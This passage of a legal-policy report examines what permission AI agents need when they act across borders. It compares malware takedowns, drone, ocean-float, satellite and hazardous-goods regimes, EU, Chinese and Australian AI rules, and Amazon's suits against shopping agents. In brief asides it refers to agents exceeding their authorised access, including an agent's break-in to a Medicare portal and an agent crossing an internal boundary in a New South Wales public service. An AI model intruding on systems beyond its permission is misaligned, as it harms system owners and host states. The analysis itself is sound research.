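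The police could not justify the deletion as urgent. By the BKA's account, the January operation had already made the infections harmless, so the police had nearly three months to ask other governments about the deletion. Rosenberg proposes that states adopt a "least intrusive means" test for such operations and let individuals complain to an international body. The test would help computer owners more than governments, because police could use the least intrusive means and still lack the host state's consent.

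The Emotet uninstaller was one simple program that did the same thing on every machine, and it still failed at a minor step, moving a file. An AI agent that worked out its own way of cleaning each computer could make a different mistake on each, in countries whose governments did not know it was operating there.

### PlugX

The clean-up of the PlugX worm began in September 2023, when the French security firm Sekoia paid $7 for the IP address of an abandoned server that had controlled a version of it. A hacking group that the US government links to China had built that version, which spread through USB drives. Infected computers around the world then began connecting to Sekoia. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that in six months the firm saw more than 2.5 million IP addresses from over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 active each day.

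Sekoia could have remotely deleted the worm from all of these computers, but it was a private company, and doing so without permission is a crime in many countries. It instead proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities would decide what happened to computers on their soil. In April 2024 it asked national police forces and cyber security centres to contact it. It then spent about a week building a website where officials could log in, see the infections in their country and choose which networks to clean.

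French prosecutors opened the operation on 18 July 2024, with Europol passing the offer to other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* gives the results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Countries that asked for data on their infected networks | 34 |
| Countries interested in disinfection | 22 |
| Countries where disinfection took place | 10 |
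| Clean-up commands sent | 59,475 |
| IP addresses that received them | 5,539 |

The operation stayed small because it left the worm in place wherever the host state had not consented to its removal. About 0.2% of the addresses Sekoia had seen received a command, though an address is not the same as a computer and many computers change theirs often. In a December 2024 report cited by The Hacker News (2024), Sekoia said that the countries asking for disinfection were not the most heavily infected, and that some had selected only particular networks.

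The US part of the PlugX operation shows how a participating state can add safeguards. U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, which covered only computers in the United States. The FBI first tested the command to check that it did not disturb other functions or collect the contents of files. It then removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The Stack's *PlugX* reports that the owners learned of this only afterwards, because the FBI feared that publicity would help the hackers. State consent therefore protected each country's control over its territory but did not give the computers' owners a say.

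The PlugX operation shows that asking first can be practical. Three months passed between Sekoia's invitation and the first disinfections, about as long as the BKA waited between quarantining Emotet and deleting it. Germany could have made a similar offer in those months, but it would have had to leave the malware in place in countries whose governments did not reply, and there would have been many of them.

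An investigator's agent could work from the same kind of list, with deletion switched off for every country that has not asked for it. Addresses sometimes point to the wrong country, so the agent would also need to stop when the evidence about a machine's location conflicts. Telling governments what they are agreeing to is harder. Sekoia had two methods, and the campaign mainly used the less intrusive one, a deletion command built into the worm. The other would also have cleaned infected USB drives, but it required running new code and rearranging people's files. Officials could compare the two and choose. If an agent decides on each machine which files to remove, officials cannot make that choice unless its operators fix the permitted actions in advance and show them to each government.

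## What permission do drones, floats, satellites and vehicles need to cross a border?

In 1929 the parties to the first general treaty on air navigation agreed that an aircraft could not fly pilotless over another party's territory without that state's special authorisation. Governments have since set rules on permission for other machines that enter foreign territory with nobody aboard, such as research floats and satellite terminals, and for dangerous goods. The rules differ most on what happens when the host state does not reply to a request.

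### Aircraft without a pilot

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, kept the 1929 rule as its Article 8. Nearly every state is a party. Under Article 8, a pilotless aircraft needs special authorisation from each state it flies over and must keep to its terms. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, applies the article to all uncrewed aircraft, whether a person steers them from the ground or software flies them alone. Both remotely controlled and uncontrolled aircraft already existed in the 1920s, so a modern drone is close to what the drafters had in mind.

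A drone operator needs authorisation from the state where the aircraft takes off and special authorisation from every other state on the route, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, an appendix to ICAO's rules of the air. States may grant the special authorisation through an agreement between them. Operators must normally apply at least seven days before the flight, and ICAO provides a form on its *Authorization* page. The application must give the route, the payload, the location of the pilot stations and the plan for a lost radio link. If the host state does not answer, the operator has no permission.

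ICAO has also been building a licensing system for these flights. In April 2024 it announced that operators would need a special certificate, in addition to a remote pilot licence and an airworthiness certificate. The operator standards became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Operators with these certificates still need the host state's permission. The certificates are also designed for flights with a licensed person in charge, so they offer no way to approve an aircraft that nobody is piloting.

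Military, customs and police aircraft come under Article 3(c), which forbids them to fly over another state without its authorisation "by special agreement or otherwise". Bradley and Nienaber, in *The Use of Drones for Cross-Border Law Enforcement and Military Purposes* (2015), argue that the convention does not really govern state drones, because Article 3(a) confines it to civil aircraft and Article 3(c) only repeats an older general rule. Other lawyers point out that Article 1 recognises every state's complete sovereignty over its airspace before that limit appears. The dispute affects which treaty a host can cite, but on either view a military drone needs its permission. (An armed strike also raises the question of force, as it did in Pakistan.)

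Most air lawyers classify an aircraft by its use, so a delivery company's drone becomes a state aircraft if police use it to follow a suspect across a border. The company's permission to fly there would then no longer be enough.

ICAO has a separate rule for uncrewed balloons. An operator that can reasonably expect its balloon to drift into another state needs that state's authorisation before launch. One authorisation can cover a series of flights, and light weather balloons are exempt.

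In early 2023 a large Chinese balloon crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States without permission. China said it was a civilian research craft that the wind had blown off course, and pleaded force majeure. The United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. China's plea was probably weak even if its account was true, since anyone who launches a balloon into the westerly winds over the Pacific can foresee that it may reach North America.

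The Chicago Convention prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States added this rule after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers aircraft with nobody aboard, so a host state has more freedom to destroy an uninvited drone in its airspace than an airliner.

### Research at sea

A coastal state's control over foreign research weakens with distance from the shore. *Marine Scientific Research*, Part XIII of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), covers equipment as well as ships, so an underwater robot needs the same permission as the vessel that launches it. Research in the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out, needs the coastal state's express consent.

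Beyond that lies the exclusive economic zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles and in which the coastal state controls fishing, oil and other resources. Research there still needs consent, but the coastal state must normally give it if the project is peaceful and adds to knowledge. It may refuse if the project:

- bears directly on finding or exploiting natural resources
- involves drilling into the seabed, explosives or harmful substances
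- involves building or using artificial islands and similar structures
- rests on inaccurate information, or comes from a state that still owes it something from earlier research

The researching state must send a full description of the project at least six months before it starts, covering the purpose, methods, equipment, exact area, dates and people in charge. Under Article 252, the coastal state has four months from receiving the description to refuse, object that the description is wrong, ask for more information or point to unmet obligations. If it does none of these, the project may begin six months after the researching state provided the description.

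This is implied consent under a treaty, with strict safeguards. Four months of silence counts only if the coastal state received the description, and permission does not arise if that state asks even one question. While a dispute between the two states is being settled, Article 265 forbids starting or continuing the research without the coastal state's express consent.

Consent can also end after the research has begun. The researching state must report any major change at once. The coastal state may suspend work that does not match the description, and may end it if the mismatch is a major change or the researchers do not correct it in a reasonable time. A team that replaced a robot following a fixed track with one that chose its own route would probably have to report it. The host in the earlier example, whose ally installed targeting software without telling it, had no such rule to rely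 on.

The researching state is liable for pollution damage and must make sure that the work complies with the convention. But the coastal state does not have to accept a binding judgment on its decision to refuse or stop a project. The researching state can take the dispute only to conciliation, which produces a recommendation.

The United Nations' *A revised guide to the implementation of the relevant provisions* (2010) reports that coastal states have generally given express consent rather than staying silent, and have approved a very high share of applications. It also reports that orders to suspend or stop research were very rare and that nobody had yet used the dispute procedures. The deadline probably matters mainly because it gives slow ministries a reason to reply.

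### Floats that drift in

The six-month procedure suits a ship with a planned course but not a float. Argo is an international programme of about 4,000 free-drifting instruments that sink to 2,000 metres and rise to the surface every ten days, measuring temperature and salinity on the way up. A float released on the high seas may drift into a country's economic zone months later, and nobody can steer it away.

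Governments disagreed about how far the law of the sea should apply to Argo profiling floats. *Climate Change and Guidelines for Argo Profiling Float Deployment* (Mateos and Gorina-Ysern, 2010) describes fierce resistance to regulating the high seas and equally fierce protection of coastal states' rights over resources. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission reached a compromise in 2008 with guidelines attached to its *Resolution EC-XLI.4*.

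The guidelines require notice instead of permission. The institution responsible for a float announces its launch beforehand through a central office, giving the type of float, the date and place of launch, what it will measure and whom to contact. Any coastal state that asks in writing also receives a warning "reasonably in advance" of each float's expected arrival in its economic zone, including the float's latest position. Once a float is inside the zone, its data are public, but the coastal state can formally bar the release of data that bear directly on natural resources.

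By March 2023 only twelve states had asked for individual warnings, according to Argo (2023). If a coastal state has not asked, a float may drift into its waters without further formality or a waiting period, and the guidelines give the state no right to keep it out.

The privilege applies only to floats in the Argo programme. An identical float outside it needs research clearance six months ahead if it might drift into a coastal state's zone. Argo floats must share their data freely and may measure only an agreed list of properties in coastal waters, including oxygen, acidity and chlorophyll. A later IOC decision, listed among Argo's governing documents, added six chemical and biological measurements and set up a process for approving more. Coastal states have thus accepted a whole class of machine because they know what it can record, and any new kind of sensor needs IOC approval.

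The compromise covers floats that drift into a foreign zone, but not floats released inside one. Euro-Argo, the European part of the programme, says such releases mostly need bilateral research clearance, and that economic zones cover about a third of the ocean Argo wants to observe. Argo (2025) warns that the paperwork and costs threaten coverage there. Scientists once had to turn down a late chance to release floats from a ship with clearance because the paperwork did not include the floats.

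Other ocean instruments have no such arrangement, although an IOC paper calls observation in exclusive economic zones essential to an effective global system. Operators of underwater gliders complained that their plans change much faster than the clearance process moves. At the IOC's 2025 assembly, several governments acknowledged that the process is complex and urged states to harmonise their procedures, but states have not yet done so.

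### Satellite terminals

A satellite needs no permission to pass over a country, because the 1967 Outer Space Treaty leaves space free for all states to use. But under the Radio Regulations, a treaty that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) administers, a private person or company needs a licence from the host country's government to operate a transmitting dish on the ground. Each government sets its own notice periods and conditions, and an unanswered application gives no right to transmit.

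Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX, has no licence in Iran, but terminals smuggled into the country work. The United States and Norway share the role of notifying administration, the government that registers a satellite network's frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Iran complained to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board. De Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran* reports that in October 2023 the board asked both governments to take "immediate action to disable Starlink terminals" in Iran.

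The terminals stayed on. According to ITU, the board later concluded that Norway had not complied with the licensing rule or with two resolutions on unauthorised terminals. The board also concluded that it had no authority to suspend a satellite network's frequencies for that reason, and it kept asking Iran to find and deactivate the terminals itself as far as it could.

Iran has continued to object to Starlink. In a January 2026 letter to the head of the ITU, which ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) examines, Iran's ambassador claimed that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink to coordinate sabotage during protests. Iran filed another submission to the board in June. In October it summoned Norway's envoy, according to *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet PressTV.

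The company can switch terminals off by country. In a January headline, de Selding (2026) contrasts Uganda, where shutting down illegal terminals took 24 hours, with Iran, where more than two years of effort had achieved nothing. The company seems to have been less willing to act in Iran. In 2022 the US government eased its sanctions so that companies could offer Iranians internet services, and many people abroad want Iranians to have a connection that their government can't cut.

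That is a strong moral argument for leaving the terminals on, but the radio rules contain no exception for users whose government censors them. Iran is therefore probably right that the terminals need a licence, whatever it wants to do with the power to refuse one. Starlink's terminals are the closest of the machines described here to a commercial AI agent, because a private company uses them to provide a service in a country where it may have no office. Iran's complaint succeeded legally but had no practical effect, because the ITU had to rely on the company's home state to control it.

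### Cars and ships

An automated car needs two permissions abroad, approval of the vehicle itself and permission for it to drive itself. The first is often easy to get because, under a 1958 agreement run by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, countries that apply the same technical regulation accept each other's approvals of vehicles and parts. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h. The UN forum that writes these regulations had planned to adopt a broader one for automated driving systems in 2026.

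A party's silence counts as agreement to a new vehicle regulation, not to a particular car. A new regulation passes unless more than a fifth of the parties that apply UN regulations object within six months, and it then takes effect for every party that did not object. A party can later stop applying a regulation by giving a year's notice. It can also bar the sale of vehicles that don't match their approval until the manufacturer corrects them.

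Each country still decides whether vehicles may drive themselves on its roads. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, Article 34 bis has counted an automated system as meeting that requirement if the system complies with domestic technical rules and domestic law on its use. This applies only within the country whose law allows the system. The driver of a car that legally drives itself on a German motorway must therefore take back control before entering a country that has not changed its law. Otherwise, the local police deal with the driver or owner as they would for any other traffic offence.

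Under UNCLOS, by contrast, foreign ships may pass through a territorial sea without permission, as long as their passage does not threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security. If it does, the coastal state may take the steps needed to stop it. Submarines and other underwater vehicles must travel on the surface and show their flag. A state has much more control over its ports, where it can set conditions of entry.

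It is less clear how these rights apply to a ship with nobody aboard, since UNCLOS also requires every ship to have a qualified master and officers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. Its members have agreed that a human master must remain responsible, though not necessarily on board. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030 that would take effect in 2032. Until then, an autonomous cargo ship's entry to a foreign port depends largely on agreement between its flag state and the port state.

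### Goods that need an answer first

Three treaties on dangerous goods use prior informed consent, under which the host state receives specified information and decides before the goods arrive. Their negotiators worried that companies would send hazards to countries without the staff to assess them, so the treaties mostly do not treat silence as consent.

Under the 1989 Basel Convention, a state that wants to export hazardous waste must notify the importing state in writing, or require the exporter to do so. The shipment may not leave until the importing state has consented in writing and the exporter has confirmed a contract for safe disposal. One notification can cover regular shipments of the same waste for up to a year. Countries on the route must also consent and have 60 days to respond. If a transit country does not reply in that time, the shipment may proceed only if that country has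 waived written consent in advance. If the exporter is at fault for waste travelling without consent, or with consent obtained by fraud, the exporting state must ensure that the waste is returned within 30 days where practicable.

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 lets countries decide whether to import a chemical or pesticide without ruling on each cargo. When the parties add a substance to the convention's list, each has nine months to say whether it will accept imports, and the secretariat circulates the answers. Exporting states must make their companies comply. If a country does not answer, companies may not send it the chemical unless it has already registered the chemical, has used it without banning it, or its authorities give explicit consent. A country that never answers loses this protection after one year.

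The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers living genetically modified organisms. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed, the importing state must receive a description and a risk assessment. It has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. Missing either deadline does not imply consent. The state can change its decision if new scientific information appears. If a shipment breaks the rules, the affected state can ask the state of origin to take back or destroy the organisms at the state of origin's expense.

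Article 17 of the protocol requires a state that knows of an accidental release to notify the countries the release may reach if serious harm is likely. No equivalent rule covered OpenAI's break-in to the Medicare portal. Such a rule would have put the duty on the US government, and would not have applied to an intrusion that minor. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is not a party to any of the three treaties.

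### The regimes side by side

| What crosses the border | Does it need the host's permission? | Notice | If the host does not reply | What the host can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil drone | Yes, special authorisation | Usually 7 days | No permission | Intercept the drone; act against the operator |
| Military or police aircraft | Yes, by agreement or otherwise | As the states agree | No permission | Claim against the state that sent it |
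| Research in an economic zone | Yes, but it must normally agree | 6 months | Permission, if 4 months pass | Suspend or end the research |
| Argo float drifting into an economic zone | No | Before arrival, to states that asked | The float may enter | No set remedy; it can bar release of resource data |
| Satellite terminal | Yes, a licence | Set by national law | No permission | Seize the terminal; complain to the ITU |
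| Automated car | Yes, through its road law | None for each trip | Existing law applies | Fine the driver or owner; bar sales |
| Ship in the territorial sea | No, if passage is innocent | Usually none | The ship may pass | Stop the passage |
| Hazardous waste | Yes, in writing | Before shipment | No permission, unless a transit state waived consent | Have the exporting state take it back |
| Listed chemicals | Yes, by a general decision | 9 months to decide after listing | No permission for a year, with exceptions | Ask the exporting state to enforce its rules |
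| Modified organisms for release | Yes, for the first shipment | 270 days to decide | No permission | Have the state of origin remove or destroy them |

### Where software agents differ

Most of these rules depend on someone being able to describe the journey beforehand. A drone operator files a route, and a research team marks its area on a chart. A company that asks an AI agent to find a figure about a skin medicine can describe the task, but it can't say in advance which servers the agent will choose.

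Argo floats have no set route, but they move slowly and report their position every ten days, so a float's owner has time to see that it is approaching a country's economic zone and write to the government. An AI agent can go from a server in Ireland to one in Kenya in well under a second. The balloon rule is more useful for agents because it depends only on which countries the operator could reasonably expect the balloon to reach. For an agent with open access to the web, though, that would be nearly every country.

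The number of border crossings causes a second problem. A drone flying from Portugal to Poland needs permission from perhaps four or five governments. An AI agent may visit sites in thirty countries within an hour for one research task, and a company may run thousands of agents at once. If each visit needed a notice like those under the Basel Convention, which gives each transit country 60 days to respond, agents would be impractical for quick tasks such as comparing train fares. Governments would also receive far more notices than they could read, so a rule that treated silence as consent would permit almost anything.

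The moment of entry is the hardest part of these rules to copy for AI agents. A drone crosses a line that both sides can find on a map, and a customs officer can stop a container at the port. An agent that opens a public page in another country has done nothing that needs a government's consent, but it may become an intruder a few requests later without moving. In the New South Wales fire statistics case, the boundary that mattered was inside a single public service, and only the parks agency could have noticed the agent crossing it.

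## What may a country demand of foreign commercial agents?

A country can set terms for the companies that sell AI agents, even though it can't stop the agents at its border as it stops drones. International law gives a foreign firm no general right to do business in another country. Unless a government has promised access in a trade agreement, it may admit foreign services on conditions and shut them out if they break those conditions.

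Italy's data protection authority has ordered two foreign chatbot developers to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It ordered OpenAI to stop at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service came back four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 the authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority then ordered it to stop.

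This kind of permission comes from domestic law, so Italy did not have to show that a foreign state was behind either company. But it needed some leverage over them, such as customers they would not want to lose.

### What the EU, China and Australia ask for

The EU's AI Act covers any firm that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model, such as the kind behind chatbots, on the EU market, wherever the firm is based. Article 2 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, also covers developers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

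Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but the Act's introduction refers to output that is "intended to be used" there, as *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, Part 2* (2024) points out. If a consultancy in New York has an AI system write a report for a local client, who forwards it to an office in Paris, Article 2 seems to cover the consultancy, while the introduction would leave it out. The article is the binding text, but courts use the introduction to interpret it, so the consultancy can't be sure whether the Act applies.

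Agents make the wording harder to apply. If an American asks an agent to book a hotel in Lyon, the hotel receives a booking that an AI system produced. The Act's definition of output includes decisions that influence "virtual environments", so a court could find that the output was used in France. This would matter little for a hotel booking, because most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

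Foreign suppliers must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the regulators and must give up the job if the developer breaks the rules. The duty has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with an exception for most open-source ones. It gives the regulator somebody within its own territory to question, which Australia lacked in the Medicare case. However, the representative does not need to know about each action an agent takes, and the Act excludes military and national security systems.

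The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow in 2028. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026, so people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Bans on systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The law also gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a larger part in enforcement (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

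China's Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 and cover companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, filing means that officials test the service and the company waits for their approval before opening it.

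The Chinese measures require output to reflect "core socialist values". Technical guidance from 2024 told companies to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. If a service run from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. Foreign companies therefore tend to work through a Chinese partner. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI on iPhones in China.

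Whether the Chinese measures apply depends on who receives the service. They would cover an agent that a company sells to the public in Shanghai, but not one that reads Chinese websites for a customer in Toronto. The EU's test is where the output is used, so it could cover more of what agents do for customers outside the EU.

Australia has announced requirements for AI companies but has not yet legislated them. On 10 November 2026 the government said it would create an AI safety regulator and write mandatory safety and security protections into its national AI standards. The regulator could penalise companies for breaching those protections, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents, Information Age reports. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess the models. The Australian Computer Society,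 a professional body, asked where the government would find people with the skills to do this.

| | European Union | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rules | In force in stages; most high-risk rules from December 2027 | In force since August 2023 | Announced November 2026; legislation planned for 2027 |
| Foreign firms covered | Those that sell in the EU or whose output is used there | Those that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Depends on the legislation |
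| Check before release | For high-risk systems, usually by the developer itself | By the regulator, if the service could influence public opinion | Independent assessment of models, on terms not yet fixed |
| Contact inside the country | Authorised representative | Usually a local partner, in practice | Depends on the legislation |
| Strongest sanction | Fines and removal from the market | Blocking | "Significant penalties" |

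### Three permissions for one purchase

Satisfying all these rules doesn't give a company permission to use any particular website. Suppose a woman in Lisbon asks an agent to order antibiotics from an online pharmacy in Germany. Her instruction allows the agent to spend her money, but the pharmacy's terms of use determine whether software may shop on its site. German law prohibits the pharmacy from selling her antibiotics without a prescription, even if she and the pharmacy both agree to the sale.

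Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that European law treats an agent as a means of expressing a person's will, so its click binds the user only within the authority she gave it. The main exception is when the shop reasonably believed that the agent had wider authority. The EU's digital identity wallet could make an agent's authority easier to check by carrying a certificate showing, for example, that the agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. Baker McKenzie notes that US law has recognised contracts made through "electronic agents" since 2000, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind.

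Neither rule obliges a website to let the agent in.

### Amazon and the shopping agents

Amazon sued the US company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that shops for its users. The assistant worked inside customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, at their request. Amazon alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and that Perplexity ignored a letter telling it to stop. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

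Amazon won the first round in court on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems. She found that Perplexity had probably broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. She relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, which had kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop.

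The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, overturned her order on 4 August. It held that the hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, using Perplexity's assistant as a tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains how much the ruling depended on the software's design. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions that the customer's computer carries out on Amazon's site. Power Ventures' own systems, by contrast, had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

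According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges also worried that Amazon's argument could make ordinary customers criminals. But they kept the ruling narrow. It was a preliminary decision about hacking law alone, and a court might treat an agent differently if it had more autonomy or if its developer's servers contacted the website directly. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

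Amazon asked the court to reconsider its August decision, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents may enter their secure systems" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the message that Muse's users then saw, which said that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also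 complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse cannot see passwords.

A customer's permission has therefore protected Perplexity, so far, from one kind of claim. It has not made Amazon serve the agent, and Amazon can block the agent by technical means without winning a lawsuit. Contract claims are also awkward for Amazon, since it is the customers who accepted its conditions. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether the ruling leaves those customers exposed instead.

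The ruling would be less helpful to a company whose agent runs on the company's own servers. In the earlier example of the Dutch user and the Kenyan ministry, the agent ran in Ireland and contacted the ministry's site in Nairobi directly, so even a court that followed the Ninth Circuit might find that the company had accessed the site. Kenyan courts would not have to follow the ruling.

Critics see website terms as a way for large companies to keep out competitors. A Lawfare article argues that platforms are denying personal agents the access they need to work, citing Salesforce, which changed its terms to stop AI search tools such as Glean from using data from its messaging service, Slack. Goldman finds no easy answer, because sites need to be able to turn away hostile visitors, but he expects them to overclaim any power the law gives them. A state can settle the question by legislation,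 for instance by requiring the largest shops to admit agents that identify themselves. State law would then override the shops' terms, just as it would override a pharmacy's offer to sell antibiotics to anyone.

### Agents that choose their tools as they work

A legal commentator named Jones argues that the AI Act is badly suited to agents because they choose foreign tools while they are running. Jones calls the problem "Agentic Tool Sovereignty". Donnelly, in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI, it need not break*, quotes Jones's view that the Act's compliance framework is "structurally inadequate" for such agents, and disagrees. The argument has three steps:

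1. The developer of a high-risk system checks that it complies before putting it on the market.
2. An agent may later call on tools, such as a payment service or a database, that belong to other companies in other countries.
3. The check therefore covers a system without some of the parts it will use, and nobody has considered the laws of the countries where those parts are.

The description of agents is accurate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. Whether the earlier check fails depends on how freely the agent chooses its tools. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, drawing on the same paper, explains that picking tools from a documented catalogue can count as behaviour the developer foresaw. If the developer tested the agent with every tool in the catalogue, using one of them does not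 require a new assessment.

Agents that find new ways of using tools are harder to fit into the Act. Adam Leon Smith, in a summary also titled *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reports the paper's position that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the developer can't trace. On this reading, the Act does deal with such an agent, contrary to Jones's objection, by keeping it off the market. The developer can then either limit the agent to a fixed set of tools and record how it uses them, or not sell it in the EU for high-risk work.

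Jones still has a point about ordinary agents. One that compares train fares isn't high-risk, so nobody has to assess it before release, and it may use tools anywhere. The Act regulates it mainly through the underlying model. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it poses a "systemic risk", in which case its provider has continuing duties to manage that risk. Those duties protect the public from dangerous models, but they don't require anyone to tell a ministry in Nairobi that an agent is about to use its server.

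A catalogue of tools is also little help in identifying the countries where an agent could act if one of the tools is a web browser. The developer would have to list the permitted sites as well, which would make the agent much less useful.

### Which country's law should the agent follow?

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to obey the legal rules that would bind a person doing the same thing. An agent would then have to work out for itself which country's rules apply. The candidates the paper lists are the countries where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are.

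An agent's action can be legal in one of the countries involved and a crime in another. Suppose a man in Texas tells an agent running in Ireland to post a joke about Thailand's king on a forum hosted in Bangkok. US law protects the joke, but insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, punishable by three to fifteen years in prison. An agent that follows the user's law posts the joke, and one that follows the law of the forum's server refuses. If the forum is hosted in Dallas but people in Thailand can read it, only the effects are in Thailand. An agent that always followed the law of the people affected would still refuse, so Thai law would limit what Texans can read on a Texan website.

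Which country's law applies also depends on the legal question. In the EU, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually governs compensation claims between private parties. A consumer normally keeps the protection of the law where she lives if the seller directs its business there. In criminal cases, courts apply their own state's law, and several states may claim jurisdiction over the same act. One purchase can fall under three countries' laws at the same time, so an agent often won't find a single country whose law governs all of it.

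Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could work out which laws apply by using location data, information about the user, contracts that name the applicable law, and regularly updated databases of each country's rules. They call for tests of how accurately agents do this, and leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the final word. One problem with leaving it to developers is that they have an interest in choosing a lenient country. A contract between a developer and its user also cannot set aside a third country's criminal law.

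An agent could at least treat the location of the machine it is about to change as a reason to stop and check. The state where the machine is located has the strongest claim to regulate what happens on it, and its police can act there. The Texan's agent would then decline to post on a server in Bangkok but could post on one in Dallas. The rule would sometimes make agents obey bad laws, and it would fail when a cloud provider hides where the machine is.

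### Fragmentation, protectionism and censorship

Almost two hundred countries could each require their own filings, tests and representatives. Large companies could afford this, but small ones might stay out of most markets, and people in small countries might lose services because their market isn't worth the paperwork. Governments could avoid some of this cost by sharing one set of rules, as the 27 EU countries do, or by accepting each other's tests, as they already do for vehicle parts. Having many sets of rules may also be less of a problem for AI agents than for human sellers, since an agent can look up the law of each country where it does business, though that doesn't help when two countries' laws conflict.

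A government can also use safety rules to favour its own companies. *Reading Between the Lines*, by the law firm King & Spalding, cites an EU report recommending that public bodies use their purchasing to strengthen "EU digital sovereignty", which could be a hurdle for foreign suppliers. Trade law limits this somewhat. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a state that has opened a sector to foreign companies may restrict them for reasons such as public order or privacy, but not as a disguised way to protect its own companies.

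Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the United States over its ban on foreign gambling websites. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the ban protected public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the same rules to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. Antigua later won the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept its market closed. The appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses today can block the result by appealing.

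Trade agreements could also limit Australia's choices. Its 2005 agreement with the United States bars either country from requiring the other's service suppliers to maintain a representative office as a condition of supplying services across the border. US companies could argue that a rule like the EU's breaches this provision. The rule might be compatible with it, because a representative can be an outside firm under contract, or the agreement's exceptions might apply.

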